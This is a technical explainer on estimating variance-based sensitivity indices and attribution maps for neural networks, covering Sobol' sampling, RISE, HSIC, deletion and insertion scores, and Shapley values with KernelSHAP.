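Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling replaces random points with quasi-random ones, which come from a low-discrepancy sequence. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of points inside a box and the volume of the box, over all boxes that start at the origin. A smaller discrepancy gives a smaller upper bound on the error of an average. Sobol' also devised the best-known low-discrepancy sequence. In one dimension it places points at 1/2, then at 1/4 and 3/4, then at the odd eighths, so each new set of points falls in the gaps between earlier ones.

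According to *Combining Normalizing Flows and Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2024), the error bound for the Sobol' sequence shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random points, and randomizing the sequence can improve this to almost N^(−3/2) for smooth functions. One more correct decimal place then takes about 10 times as many points, or about 5 times with randomization, instead of 100 times. Both Sobol' rates leave out a power of log N that grows with the number of dimensions, and the sampling scheme needs 2d dimensions, one for each column of A and B. For 64 image blocks, that means 128 dimensions, and the bound is too large to be useful at any practical N. Quasi-random points may still help there if the output depends mainly on a few inputs or on simple combinations, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

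A and B must come from different columns of one sequence with 2d dimensions. If the analyst started the same d-dimensional sequence twice, A and B would be identical, and replacing a column of A with the matching column of B would change nothing.

In *sensobol*, Puy and colleagues call quasi-random points the safest choice when a function's behaviour is unknown, although random points can give more accurate indices when interactions among many inputs matter. Another option is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into N slices and puts one point in each. Zhang and Chen report that it can reduce the variance of pick-freeze estimators but does not make the error fall faster as N grows.

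### Intervals and negative indices

To put a confidence interval on an index, an analyst can use the bootstrap, which resamples the existing results:

1. Draw N row numbers at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each selected row, take the outputs of A, B and all the hybrids together, since the estimators compare runs from the same row.
3. Recalculate every index.
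4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each index.

The bootstrap needs no further forward passes, and SciPy offers it for both first-order and total indices. However, it treats the rows as independent, and quasi-random points are not. A better method for such points is to scramble the digits of the sequence at random, which keeps the points evenly spread and makes each one uniformly distributed. The analyst repeats the whole analysis with several scramblings, which requires new forward passes. *Variance Reduction in the Fokker-Planck Particle Method for Rarefied Gases* (2026) explains that a variance can be calculated only because of the randomization.

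True indices lie between 0 and 1, but estimates can fall outside this range. Jansen's first-order formula subtracts a ratio from 1. When the index is close to 0, the ratio is close to 1, so a small error in the ratio can make the estimate negative. For x2 in y1, with a standard error of 0.045 at N = 1,000, about half the estimates would be below 0, and a value of −0.04 would not be unusual. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) gives a similar example, with negative first-order estimates for an input that interacts with another. The documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, notes that a first-order estimate can even exceed the total-order estimate before the estimates have converged.

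Jansen's estimate of the total index cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares divided by a variance. This makes it better than the first-order estimate for finding inputs that have no effect on the output. For y2, x1 has a total index of exactly 0 in any sample, while its first-order estimate fluctuates around 0.

Formulas that use products of outputs have a similar problem. They estimate V_i as E[y·y′] − E[y]·E[y′], where y and y′ are the outputs of two runs that share only x_i, and this is a small difference between two large numbers when the mean output is large. *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices* describes one remedy, which is to subtract the mean from the outputs before multiplying them. For indices below about 0.1, Zhang and Chen recommend a formula by Art Owen that multiplies two differences between outputs, but it takes four sets of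 runs instead of two. Setting negative estimates to 0 biases the sum of the indices upwards, because the positive errors remain.

### Estimates from an ordinary random sample

Pick-freeze needs runs at specially chosen points, and their number grows with d. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2026), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, calculate that 1,000 runs with 99 inputs leave only ten rows for each first-order index. They propose an estimator that works on any random sample of inputs and outputs:

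1. Sort the N runs by the value of x_i.
2. Multiply each output by the next one in this order, and the last by the first.
3. Take the mean of these products, subtract the squared mean output and divide by the variance.

When the runs are sorted by x_i, neighbours have almost the same x_i but unrelated values of the other inputs, so they behave like a pick-freeze pair that shares only x_i. The analyst re-sorts the same runs for each input, so the number of forward passes does not depend on the number of inputs d.

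Gamboa and colleagues tested the estimator on a standard function with six inputs. With 700 runs, the root-mean-square error for the first input's index was about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for pick-freeze. With 70 runs, the errors were 0.11 for the estimator and 0.34 for pick-freeze. Klein and Rochet (2023), in *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference*, improved the method by also multiplying outputs two or more places apart in the sorted list. A suitable combination of the resulting estimates reaches the lowest variance theoretically possible for large samples.

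The main limitation is that sorting by one input gives only first-order indices. For y1, it would correctly give x2 and x3 an index of 0 but miss 4/7 of the variance. The first-order indices sum to only 3/7 here, and a sum below 1 is a sign that some variance is missing. The theorem behind the method's confidence intervals also assumes that the function is twice differentiable in x_i. Many networks do not strictly satisfy this condition because they use units whose response has a sharp bend.

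For pairs of inputs, nearest neighbours can replace the sorted list. In *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026), nearest-neighbour estimates of two main effects and one interaction came close to the true values with 1,000 samples. Total indices are much harder to estimate because they need pairs of runs that match on every input except one. A thousand random points have close neighbours along one axis, but hardly any two are close on seven inputs at once.

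A third approach uses the bins from the scatterplot. It averages the variance of the output within each bin, divides this average by the total variance and subtracts the result from 1. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, applied this to networks whose weights are stored in analog memory devices, which add a random error to each weight. They wanted to find out which errors matter, so the inputs to the analysis were the weights rather than the pixels. In a small network that detects bright spots in satellite images, 50,000 samples narrowed 10,696 weights to 209 that probably matter. In an image classifier, 750,000 samples narrowed 174,128 weights to 1,205. Pick-freeze with N = 1,000 would have taken 174 million runs for the classifier, and it was impossible anyway because nobody could set the stored values individually.

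Noise becomes a serious problem with so many inputs. Portone and colleagues tested a function with 1,000 inputs whose true first-order indices add up to 0.35. With 1,000 samples, the positive estimates alone added up to 4.37. They used the negative estimates, which can only be errors, to measure the noise, and discarded every index below four times this level. The sum fell to 0.18, so the filter also removed some real effects. Even with 100,000 samples, the filtered sum was only 0.29. For the image classifier, the indices left after filtering added up to 0.28. Portone and colleagues think that interactions account for much of the remaining variance, but the method cannot measure them.

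The estimate also depends on how the bins are chosen. Bins with equal numbers of points are wide at the ends of a bell-shaped distribution. If the average output changes a lot within such a bin, the estimator attributes this change to other inputs, and the index is too low. In one test, the error was still large with 100,000 samples, but bins of equal width reduced it.

### Fitting a simpler model

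A surrogate model is a fast-running approximation that the analyst fits to a limited number of network runs and then uses in place of the network. Polynomial chaos, a common type, writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the perturbation distribution. The analyst can then compute the indices directly from the weights. Each polynomial except the constant contributes the square of its weight times the average square of the polynomial to the surrogate's variance. The index for a set of inputs is the share of that variance contributed by the polynomials that involve exactly those inputs.

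For uniform inputs on [−1, 1], two of the polynomials are x1 and x2·x3. The output y1 has weights of 1 and 2 on these and 0 on all others. Their average squares are 1/3 and 1/9, so the variance of y1 has two parts, 1² × 1/3 = 1/3 and 2² × 1/9 = 4/9. These two parts give every first-order, second-order and total index without further sampling.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, used this method on a network that classifies photographs of weld seams. They changed the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph 1,000 times and fitted polynomials up to the fourth degree to the log-odds of the prediction. The indices were:

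| Input or combination | Index |
|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.37 |
| Brightness | 0.171 |
| Rotation | 0.11 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.061 |

Adding the four rows that include tilt gives a total index of 0.69 for tilt. Interactions account for about 35% of the variance. The relative error of the fit was 0.057, so an index as small as 0.03 is doubtful. Bahr and colleagues also tested a network that checks the emblems on BMW cars, using 100 real photographs with different lighting and rotation. The interaction between rotation and brightness had the largest index, 0.403, followed by rotation alone at 0.368 and brightness alone at 0.229.

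Francom and Nachtsheim compared a surrogate with direct sampling on their ten-input model of material strength. The surrogate, built from adaptive splines (polynomials joined end to end), needed 1,000 runs to match the first-order and total indices from two million direct runs. Pick-freeze estimates from about 1,000 runs had relatively wide uncertainty ranges. The surrogate was the most accurate up to tens of thousands of runs. Beyond that, direct sampling was better because its error keeps shrinking as runs are added, while some of the surrogate's error remains.

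Surrogates also work when the analyst has only a fixed dataset and cannot run the original system. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, fits a machine learning model to such data, sets x_i to each of several values, and averages the predictions over the recorded values of the other inputs. The variance of these averages, divided by the variance of the predictions, estimates the first-order index. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the true index if the inputs are independent and the fitted model's error goes to zero as the data grow. With finite data, the indices describe the fitted model, so they omit any interaction it missed. Held-out data can show how large the missing part is.

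The number of inputs limits this approach. Polynomials up to the fourth degree have 35 weights for three inputs, 495 for the eight inputs of the diabetes network and 814,385 for 64 image blocks. Keeping only the most useful polynomials can reduce these numbers, but Palar and colleagues caution that the indices are still difficult to estimate from few data points when there are many inputs. If derivatives are available, they can provide upper bounds on the total indices. For a black-box image classifier, Fel and colleagues used Jansen's estimator with quasi-random points and reduced the number of inputs by treating the values of a coarse mask as the inputs.

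## Sensitivity maps of images and text from random masks

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. Estimating a total index for each of them with N = 1,000 would take about 150 million forward passes. Three black-box methods avoid this by laying a coarse grid over the image and perturbing whole cells. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image. The Sobol' attribution method estimates the total index of each cell, and HSIC attribution measures the statistical dependence between a cell and the output.

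### From pixels to mask cells

The analyst draws a small mask with one value per cell, enlarges it to the size of the image and uses it to dim or hide parts of the image. For a 224 by 224 image, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels. Because the image and the network stay fixed, the output depends only on the 49 mask values. The analyst draws these values independently, which satisfies the main condition for Sobol' indices even though neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related. The resulting scores describe the effect of hiding a cell in this one image.

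Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (*RISE*, 2018) give two reasons for not masking pixels independently. Scattered changes to single pixels can sharply shift a classifier's output, as in adversarial attacks. There are also 2 to the power of 50,176 ways to mask individual pixels, and a larger set of masks takes more samples to cover.

A 7 by 7 map loses detail because it can't separate two features that share a cell. A finer grid has more cells to score, and each cell hides less of the image. Bahr and colleagues use three whole-image inputs, which need no grid, but the indices for those inputs can't show which region matters.

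### RISE

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. It scores a pixel by the average output over the masked images in which that pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

Here x is the image, M is a random mask, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, λ is the position of a pixel and f is the probability of the chosen class. For a mask of zeros and ones, M(λ) is 1 when the pixel is visible and 0 otherwise, so the same average can use all the masks:

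S(λ) = E[f(x ⊙ M) · M(λ)] / E[M(λ)]

Petsiuk and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, each with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring values so that the mask has no sharp edges. The mask now also has values between 0 and 1.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
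4. Multiply the image by the mask and run the network.
5. Repeat N times, add up the masks weighted by their outputs, and divide by N times the average mask value.

The experiments used 4,000 masks for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. The same forward passes produce a map for every class. For example, in a photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also gave some probability to "cow", and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The method also works for image captions, where each word has its own map based on its probability given the image and the preceding words.

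A RISE map has a background level, which becomes visible when the formula is written with a covariance:

S(λ) = E[f] + Cov(f, M(λ)) / E[M(λ)]

A pixel that has no effect has a covariance of 0, so its score is the average output E[f]. Only differences from this background level are informative. The background also adds noise, because step 5 divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, while the actual number varies. Out of 8,000 masks, about 4,000 show a given pixel, with a standard deviation of 45. This alone makes the scores of irrelevant pixels vary by about 1% of the background level.

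### The Sobol' attribution method

Fel and colleagues treat the mask values as the inputs of a variance-based analysis. They use the pick-freeze scheme with Jansen's estimator and points from a Sobol' sequence. Each row of A, B and the hybrid matrices is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 per cell. The analyst enlarges each mask, uses it to blend the image towards the baseline value, and runs the network on the result. The cells' total indices, smoothly enlarged to the size of the image, form the map.

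With an 11 by 11 grid and N = 32, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes. Because an N of 32 is very small, the method can rank cells whose effects differ widely, but its individual values are imprecise. In the three-input example, the total index of x2 for y1 is 0.57, and its standard error with 32 random rows would be about 0.17.

Because total indices have no sign, Fel and colleagues also tested a signed version. They hid each cell once on its own and made its index positive if the score fell and negative if it rose. They recommend this version for photographs with several kinds of object, where hiding an object other than the one being scored may cause most of the variance.

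### HSIC attribution

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced variance with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of how far two random variables are from being independent. It compares pairs of samples using two similarity functions, called kernels. For a mask cell with values m and m′ in two samples, the kernel k depends only on whether the values are the same. For the outputs y and y′, the similarity falls smoothly with distance:

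l(y, y′) = exp(−(y − y′)² / 2σ²)

The width σ is the median of the outputs. The general definition of HSIC is

HSIC = E[k·l] + E[k]·E[l] − 2·E[E[k | m]·E[l | y]]

where each average is over independent pairs of samples. If each cell is visible with probability 1/2, this simplifies to

HSIC = ¼ · (average l when m = m′ − average l when m ≠ m′)

Two outputs are more alike when their masks agree on a cell that matters. If the cell has no effect, agreement doesn't change their similarity, and the score is 0.

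1. Draw p binary masks by Latin hypercube sampling and run the network on each masked image.
2. Build a p by p table L with the similarity of every pair of outputs.
3. For each cell, build a table K with the similarity of every pair of mask values.
4. Subtract the row and column averages, which is the role of the matrix H in the estimate trace(KHLH) / (p − 1)².

Only step 1 runs the network, and every cell uses the same p outputs. For a 7 by 7 grid, Novello and colleagues used 764 masks in a fast version and 1,536 in a more accurate one. Pick-freeze with 1,536 rows would take 78,336 passes on the same grid. RISE also uses one sample for all cells, but it doesn't subtract the averages, so the noisy background remains in its scores.

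### Three maps of one function

The running example shows that the methods measure different things. Suppose the input is (1, 1, 1), the baseline value is 0 and each input stays visible with probability 1/2. Then y1 = m1 + 2·m2·m3 and y2 = m2, where each m is 0 or 1. The exact scores, with σ = 1 for HSIC, are:

| Output and score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, RISE | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| y1, total index | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
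| y1, HSIC | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| y2, RISE | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y2, total index | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y2, HSIC | 0 | 0.098 | 0 |

For y1, RISE ranks the three inputs equally because showing any of them raises the average output from 1 to 1.5. The total index ranks x2 and x3 highest because it includes their interaction. HSIC ranks x1 highest because showing x1 always changes the output, whereas showing x2 changes it only half the time. With a very wide kernel, the three HSIC scores would be almost equal. The RISE scores of 0.5 for y2 are background.

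RISE and HSIC can also miss an input completely. Novello and colleagues give the example of a function that is 1 when its first input is low and exactly one of the other two is high, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only the second input, or only the third, does not change the probability of a 1, so both have an HSIC of 0. With 10,000 samples, their estimated HSICs were below 0.00001, compared with 0.018 for the first input. Their RISE scores would also equal the background, although all three inputs have a total index of 2/3. Novello and colleagues developed a version of HSIC for pairs of cells that can detect such cases.

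### Deletion and insertion scores

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers test maps by how well they predict the effect of removing or restoring pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores for this, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the analyst removes pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a lower score is better. For insertion, the analyst starts with a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is again the area under the curve, but a higher score is better.

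For example, suppose an image has four regions and the class probability is 0.9. If a map ranks the decisive region first, the probabilities as regions are deleted might be 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a deletion score of 0.25. If the map ranks that region third, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score rises to 0.56.

Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these scores to comparisons with objects that people had outlined, because a network may recognize a car partly by the road. They set deleted pixels to a constant value, since a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because restoring an oval region on a blank canvas might make the network detect a balloon. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. Grad-CAM, which combines a late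 layer's activations with gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

### The results of 2021 and 2022

Fel and colleagues computed deletion scores on 2,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and Novello and colleagues used 1,000. These are the scores for ResNet50, with the more accurate version of HSIC:

| Method | Deletion, 2021 | Deletion, 2022 | Insertion, 2021 | Insertion, 2022 |
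|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.546 | 0.554 |
| Sobol' | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| HSIC | – | 0.105 | – | 0.481 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.138 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Integrated Gradients averages derivatives along a straight line from a baseline image to the input. In the 2021 test, the Sobol' method had the best deletion score of the black-box methods on all four networks, but Integrated Gradients was better on three. On ResNet50, ranking pixels at random scored 0.235. Hiding one 20-by-20-pixel patch at a time scored 0.350, worse than random, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.142 for a sliding window of 64 by 64 pixels, so the size of the hidden region seems to matter a great deal.

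In 2022, HSIC had the best deletion score of the black-box methods on all four networks, using at most 1,536 passes. Even its 764-pass version scored better than RISE and Sobol'. RISE was clearly ahead on insertion. RISE and Sobol' ranked differently on deletion in the two tests. The Sobol' score was the same in both, but the RISE score fell from 0.127 to 0.114, a change larger than the gap between the two methods in either test, so their ranking on ResNet50 is uncertain. The insertion scores are not comparable with the 0.727 from 2018, because the later tests started from a plain image instead of a blurred one.

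Interactions between cells appear to matter. When Fel and colleagues ranked the cells by first-order indices instead of total indices, the deletion score rose from 0.121 to 0.170 on ResNet50, with similar increases on the other networks. Part of the increase may be noise, since Jansen's estimator is less precise for first-order indices than for total indices when effects are small.

Novello and colleagues also set a random 20% of the image to the baseline value and compared the fall in the output with the sum of the map's scores for the hidden part. The correlation on ResNet50 was 0.230 for Sobol', 0.187 for HSIC and 0.182 for RISE, with margins of about 0.03. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A map can rank the most important regions first and still poorly predict how much the output falls when an arbitrary part of the image is hidden.

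### How fast the maps settle

Fel and colleagues also measured how many passes each method needs before its map stops changing. They made a reference map with 10,000 passes and calculated its rank correlation with maps from fewer passes. Both methods used a 7 by 7 grid, and the results are averages over 500 images on the network EfficientNet. The correlation was 0.8 for Sobol' and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 passes, and 0.97 for Sobol' and 0.73 for RISE after 7,000.

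The test compared each method with itself, so it measures stability and not accuracy. The figure of 0.73 also suggests that the RISE map was still changing at 10,000 passes. Much of this instability may be in the background, where small errors can reorder pixels with nearly equal scores. Deletion scores depend mostly on the top-ranked pixels and settle sooner. For the Sobol' method on ResNet50, the deletion score was 0.151 with 492 passes, 0.123 with 1,968 and 0.121 with 3,936. In a similar test with 13,000-pass reference maps for 100 images, Novello and colleagues found that HSIC settled faster than the other two methods.

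### Leaving out words

For text, the mask decides which words remain. Fel and colleagues kept a word when its mask value was above 0.5, so each altered text lost half of its words on average. They tested the method on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, using two networks that classify sentiment: BERT, a pretrained language model, and a smaller recurrent network (LSTM). The word deletion score works like the image version, removing up to 20 words in order of importance. Lower is again better:

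| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol', signed | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol' | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Leaving out one word at a time, the simplest method, scored best on both networks even though it ignores interactions. Fel and colleagues explain that removing half of the words often removes the few that determine the sentiment, so the effect of any other word is measured in a text that has already lost its main evidence. The missing sign is also a problem, because deleting a word that counts against the predicted sentiment raises the score. When they removed only 10% of the words on average, the signed version improved from 0.598 to 0.553 on BERT, and with 5% it reached 0.527, about the same as leaving out one word.

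### Why deletion and insertion disagree

A map scores well on deletion if it ranks highly the parts the network needs, and on insertion if it ranks highly parts that are sufficient on their own. Suppose a classifier can recognize a cat from either its face or its tail. Removing only the face leaves the score high, so a good deletion order needs both parts near the top, while a good insertion order needs only one. If the classifier needs both parts to recognize the cat, removing either one lowers the score, so deletion needs only one near the top and insertion needs both.

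Novello and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how sharp the maps are. With a sharp map, deletion removes the key region quickly, which improves the deletion score. With a spread-out map, insertion restores some of the surroundings along with the object, which helps when most of the image is still blank. They tested this by varying the grid size of HSIC on MobileNetV2. Going from a 6 by 6 to a 10 by 10 grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but lowered the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. This may partly explain the low insertion scores of the Sobol' method, which used an 11 by 11 grid.

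However, their own object-detection results do not fit this pattern. On 1,000 images with the detector YOLOv4, HSIC had a worse deletion score than a version of RISE (0.088 against 0.074) and a better insertion score (0.658 against 0.634). The RISE maps were often blurrier, so by this explanation RISE should have had the worse deletion score and the better insertion score.

Both research groups consider deletion the better test because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one. This argument is reasonable, but their methods also do better on deletion, so reporting both scores is safer.

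### Testing a method with its own perturbation

These scores may favour the methods they are meant to evaluate. Novello and colleagues, for example, set pixels to 0 both when they build a map and when they calculate its deletion score. If blackening part of an image changes the network's output for reasons unrelated to its normal behaviour, the map and the test share an error, and the score can still be excellent.

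The text results support this objection. The score improves when 5% of the words are removed, because the masks are then closer to the early steps of the deletion test. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It adds image regions one at a time, choosing at each step the one that most improves an objective. The largest terms in this objective reward a strong response to the selected regions and a weak response to the rest of the image, which is nearly what insertion and deletion measure. The paper reports average improvements over earlier methods of 36.3% in insertion and 39.6% in deletion. These gains show that the search works well, but they are weak evidence that the maps are more accurate in any other sense.

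Using the same perturbation as the test does not guarantee a good score, though. Hiding one patch at a time also blackens pixels, and it did worse than a random order in the 2021 test. RISE also had the best insertion score in 2018, even though that test started from a blurred image, which RISE's masks never produce. A low deletion score shows that a map ranks the regions well for the type of removal used in the test. The ranking may not hold for other changes to the image, which need their own tests.

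### Tests on newer networks

The four image classifiers in the 2021 and 2022 tests date from 2019 or earlier. They are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and let distant patches influence each other directly. The 2025 and 2026 tests suggest that results for one type do not reliably hold for the other.

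*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 methods, including RISE, on one convolutional network and seven newer designs. It measured how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel does so 61% of the time. RISE's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box 82% of the time on the convolutional network, ResNet-50, where eight of the eleven methods tested reached at least 92%, and 73% of the time on a standard vision transformer. The rankings of the methods on different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35. RISE's maps did change little when the image changed slightly, and on the standard transformer only one method was more stable. However, the test used a single random seed, so it does not show how much a RISE map changes with a new set of masks.

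Deletion and insertion also disagree on newer networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared RISE with methods that use a network's internal values, on 200 photographs of defective products:

| Network | Deletion, internal method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, internal method | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
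| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

The internal method was Grad-CAM for the first three networks and attention maps for ViT-Tiny. On ResNet18 and the transformer Swin-Tiny, RISE scored much worse than Grad-CAM on deletion but better on insertion. On ViT-Tiny, the attention maps scored worse than RISE on deletion but overlapped more with the actual defects (0.244 against 0.116). The results also depended on the images. On a dataset of semiconductor wafers, RISE had deletion scores below 0.13 for every type of network.

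RISE and HSIC often highlight the same region as most important. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studied six recent vision models and found that the peak of the HSIC map usually fell in a high-scoring part of the RISE map. The paper also ranked the models by how well people could locate the regions that each map highlighted. The rankings based on RISE and HSIC had a correlation of 0.714, but with only six models this could be due to chance (p = 0.111).

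Larger models may be harder to map with random masks. Chen and colleagues restored image regions one at a time and counted the steps where the model's response changed abruptly. Models with more parameters or more training data had more of these jumps. A jump can occur when regions matter only in combination, but a single important region can also cause one. If combinations cause the jumps, averaging over random masks may blur effects that appear only when certain regions are visible together.

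None of these newer tests covers text, so the evidence for the Sobol' method on text still comes from the 2021 experiments with BERT and the LSTM. Sentiment classification is also an easy case for leaving out single words, because one strong adjective can determine the answer. Leaving out single words is less suitable when the answer depends on several passages together. But the BERT result suggests that removing half of the document at random would often destroy the answer, so the share of text to remove needs testing for each task.

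## Shapley values estimated from sampled input subsets

Leaving out one word at a time gives misleading scores when words interact. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a product review a score of 0 with neither word of the phrase "never fails", −1 with only one of them, and +1 with both. Removing either word from the full phrase lowers the score from 1 to −1, so each word has a leave-one-out score of 2. These scores add up to 4, although the whole phrase raises the output by only 1. Scoring each word by adding it on its own is no better, because both words then get −1.

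The Shapley value of a word is its average effect on the score over all orders in which the analyst can add the words. If "never" comes first, it changes the score by −1, and "fails" then changes it by +2. In the opposite order, "fails" contributes −1 and "never" contributes +2. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, and the two values add to the total change of 1. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

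### The value function and the four axioms

Applying the rule to a network requires a value function v, which gives the model's scalar output v(S) when only the inputs in subset S are kept. In the simplest version, all other inputs take their baseline values, and each v(S) requires one forward pass. Other versions average the output over replacement values from a dataset, with or without conditioning on the kept inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential choice in this kind of analysis.

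With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum covers every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the d! possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs and the output with none.
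- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same contribution to every subset have the same score.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output has a score of 0.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

For "never fails", symmetry gives the two words equal scores and efficiency makes the scores sum to 1, so each word gets 0.5. More generally, any value function can be written as a constant plus one term for each non-empty subset T of the inputs, which adds an amount a_T when all the inputs in T are present. The dummy axiom gives inputs outside T nothing from this term, while symmetry and efficiency give each input in T an equal share, a_T divided by the size of T. By linearity, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the terms. In the example, each word has a term of −1 and the pair has an interaction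 term of +3, so each word's score is −1 + 3/2 = 0.5.

The same calculation works for y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline value of 0. The term x1 adds 1, and the product adds 2 when both x2 and x3 are present, which they share equally, so all three inputs have a Shapley value of 1. Leaving out one input at a time gives 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5, while the output changes by only 3.

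The equal split also hides whether inputs interact. Two words that each add 0.5 regardless of the other have the same Shapley values as "never" and "fails", which do interact.

### Permutation sampling

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d subsets. Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over random ones:

1. Run the network with every input at its baseline value, and once with every input kept.
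2. Draw a random order of the inputs.
3. Starting from the baseline, restore the inputs one at a time in that order and run the network after each step.
4. Record each change in the output as the contribution of the input just restored.
5. Repeat with new random orders and average the contributions of each input.

Each order resembles a Morris trajectory, but it always starts at the baseline and ends at the input under study. The contributions within one order add up to the total change, so the estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of orders. The analyst reuses the runs from step 1 for every order, so each order needs d − 1 new forward passes. With 64 image blocks, 1,000 orders take 63,002 forward passes, close to the 66,000 for pick-freeze with N = 1,000.

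In the two-word example, each contribution is −1 or +2 with equal probability, so the true value is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. Averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.15. Pairing each order with its reverse would give exactly 0.5. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) credits Castro and colleagues with the basic method and lists many refinements, including stratified sampling, which can divide the samples among subset sizes.

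### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each run contributes to the estimates for only two neighbouring inputs in the order. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses each run to estimate the scores of all the inputs at once. It fits an additive model that predicts v(S) as v(∅), the output with no inputs kept, plus a score β_i for each input in S. The fit minimizes the squared prediction errors, giving each subset the weight

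w(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

With these weights, the best-fitting scores over all subsets are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so the additive model must match the network's output on both. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights to replace the ones in LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear model to masked inputs but chooses its weights by rule of thumb.

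Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the sampled version as follows:

1. Run the network with no inputs kept and with all inputs kept.
2. Draw a subset size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s·(d − s)), then draw a random subset of that size. This replaces the weights in the regression.
3. Run the network on n such subsets.
4. Find the scores that minimize the average of (v(∅) + Σ β_i − v(S))² over the n subsets, where the sum covers the inputs in S, subject to all d scores adding up to the total change.

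Step 4 has a direct solution. Let z be a subset's mask of zeros and ones, A the average of z·zᵀ over the sample, and b the average of z·(v(z) − v(∅)). Then

β = A⁻¹(b − c·1)

where 1 is a vector of ones and the number c makes the scores add up correctly.

The method samples very small and very large subsets more often than mid-sized ones. For an image with 64 blocks, about one mask in five shows only one block or hides only one. If each block stayed visible with probability 1/2, as in RISE, such masks would practically never occur.

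For "never fails", the regression fits only the scores of the two single words. It minimizes (β₁ + 1)² + (β₂ + 1)² subject to β₁ + β₂ = 1, which gives β₁ = β₂ = 0.5. The fitted model predicts a score of 0.5 for either word alone, but the true score is −1. Even exact Shapley values can therefore poorly predict the network's output on part of its input.

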